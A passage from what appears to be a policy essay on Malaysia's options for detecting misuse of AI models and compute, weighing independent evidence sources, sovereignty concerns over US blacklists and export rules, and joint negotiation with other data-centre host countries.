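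Copies of the operator's records are still useful, since Malaysia currently has almost nothing. But it should spend any additional money on evidence that doesn't come from the operator, such as customs records, bank transfers and unannounced visits. For fraud, victims' complaints can point to gangs that OpenAI's software never flagged. An agency can test how independent its sources are by checking how many of the cases it found through complaints the company had already noticed. If the company already knew of nearly all of them, the complaints add little.

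### The sovereignty objection

A country that accepts foreign help can end up adopting foreign priorities. Malaysia's long-standing policy is to recognise only sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council. Yet The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that when the US blacklisted seven companies, Malaysia's trade ministry had the investment agency Mida tell data centres not to serve them. Asked about the new US rules, Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said, "We will comply". Critics can reasonably ask whether Malaysia or the US decides which businesses may operate in Johor.

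Bengio and colleagues list restricted sovereignty among the drawbacks of international coordination, along with slow negotiations and less room for countries to try their own rules. Dependence on the United States can also grow. Analysts expect American companies to take a larger share of Malaysia's data centres because they are exempt from the new import licence, which would leave American companies holding even more of the records. Washington can also withdraw what it supplies. The suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026 lasted only until 1 July, but foreign agencies that used them had no say in when it began or ended.

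A small state can't on its own build the capability to detect misuse of AI models and compute. Malaysia, for example, can't obtain OpenAI's chat logs or Nvidia's sales records by passing a law. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that the power to govern AI through chips is uneven around the world because it depends on having the chips on one's territory. Malaysia at least has data centres to inspect, while a country with none has even fewer ways to detect misuse. Refusing help would leave both countries with less information and wouldn't free them from US export rules, which apply to American chips whether or not the host state cooperates.

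This is a convincing reason to accept information, but it doesn't oblige a state to do what the sender wants. When OpenAI warns the police about a user, local officers still decide whether to visit them. A blacklist leaves much less room for judgement, so Malaysia could ask the US government for the evidence against each company and examine it under Malaysian law before telling operators to turn the company away.

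Malaysia could also negotiate alongside other countries. The five countries that now need import licences have about 7 to 9 per cent of the world's operating data centre capacity, according to DBS, and American cloud companies want to build more there. If the five asked together for copies of the monthly shipment reports, Washington would find them harder to ignore than Malaysia alone.
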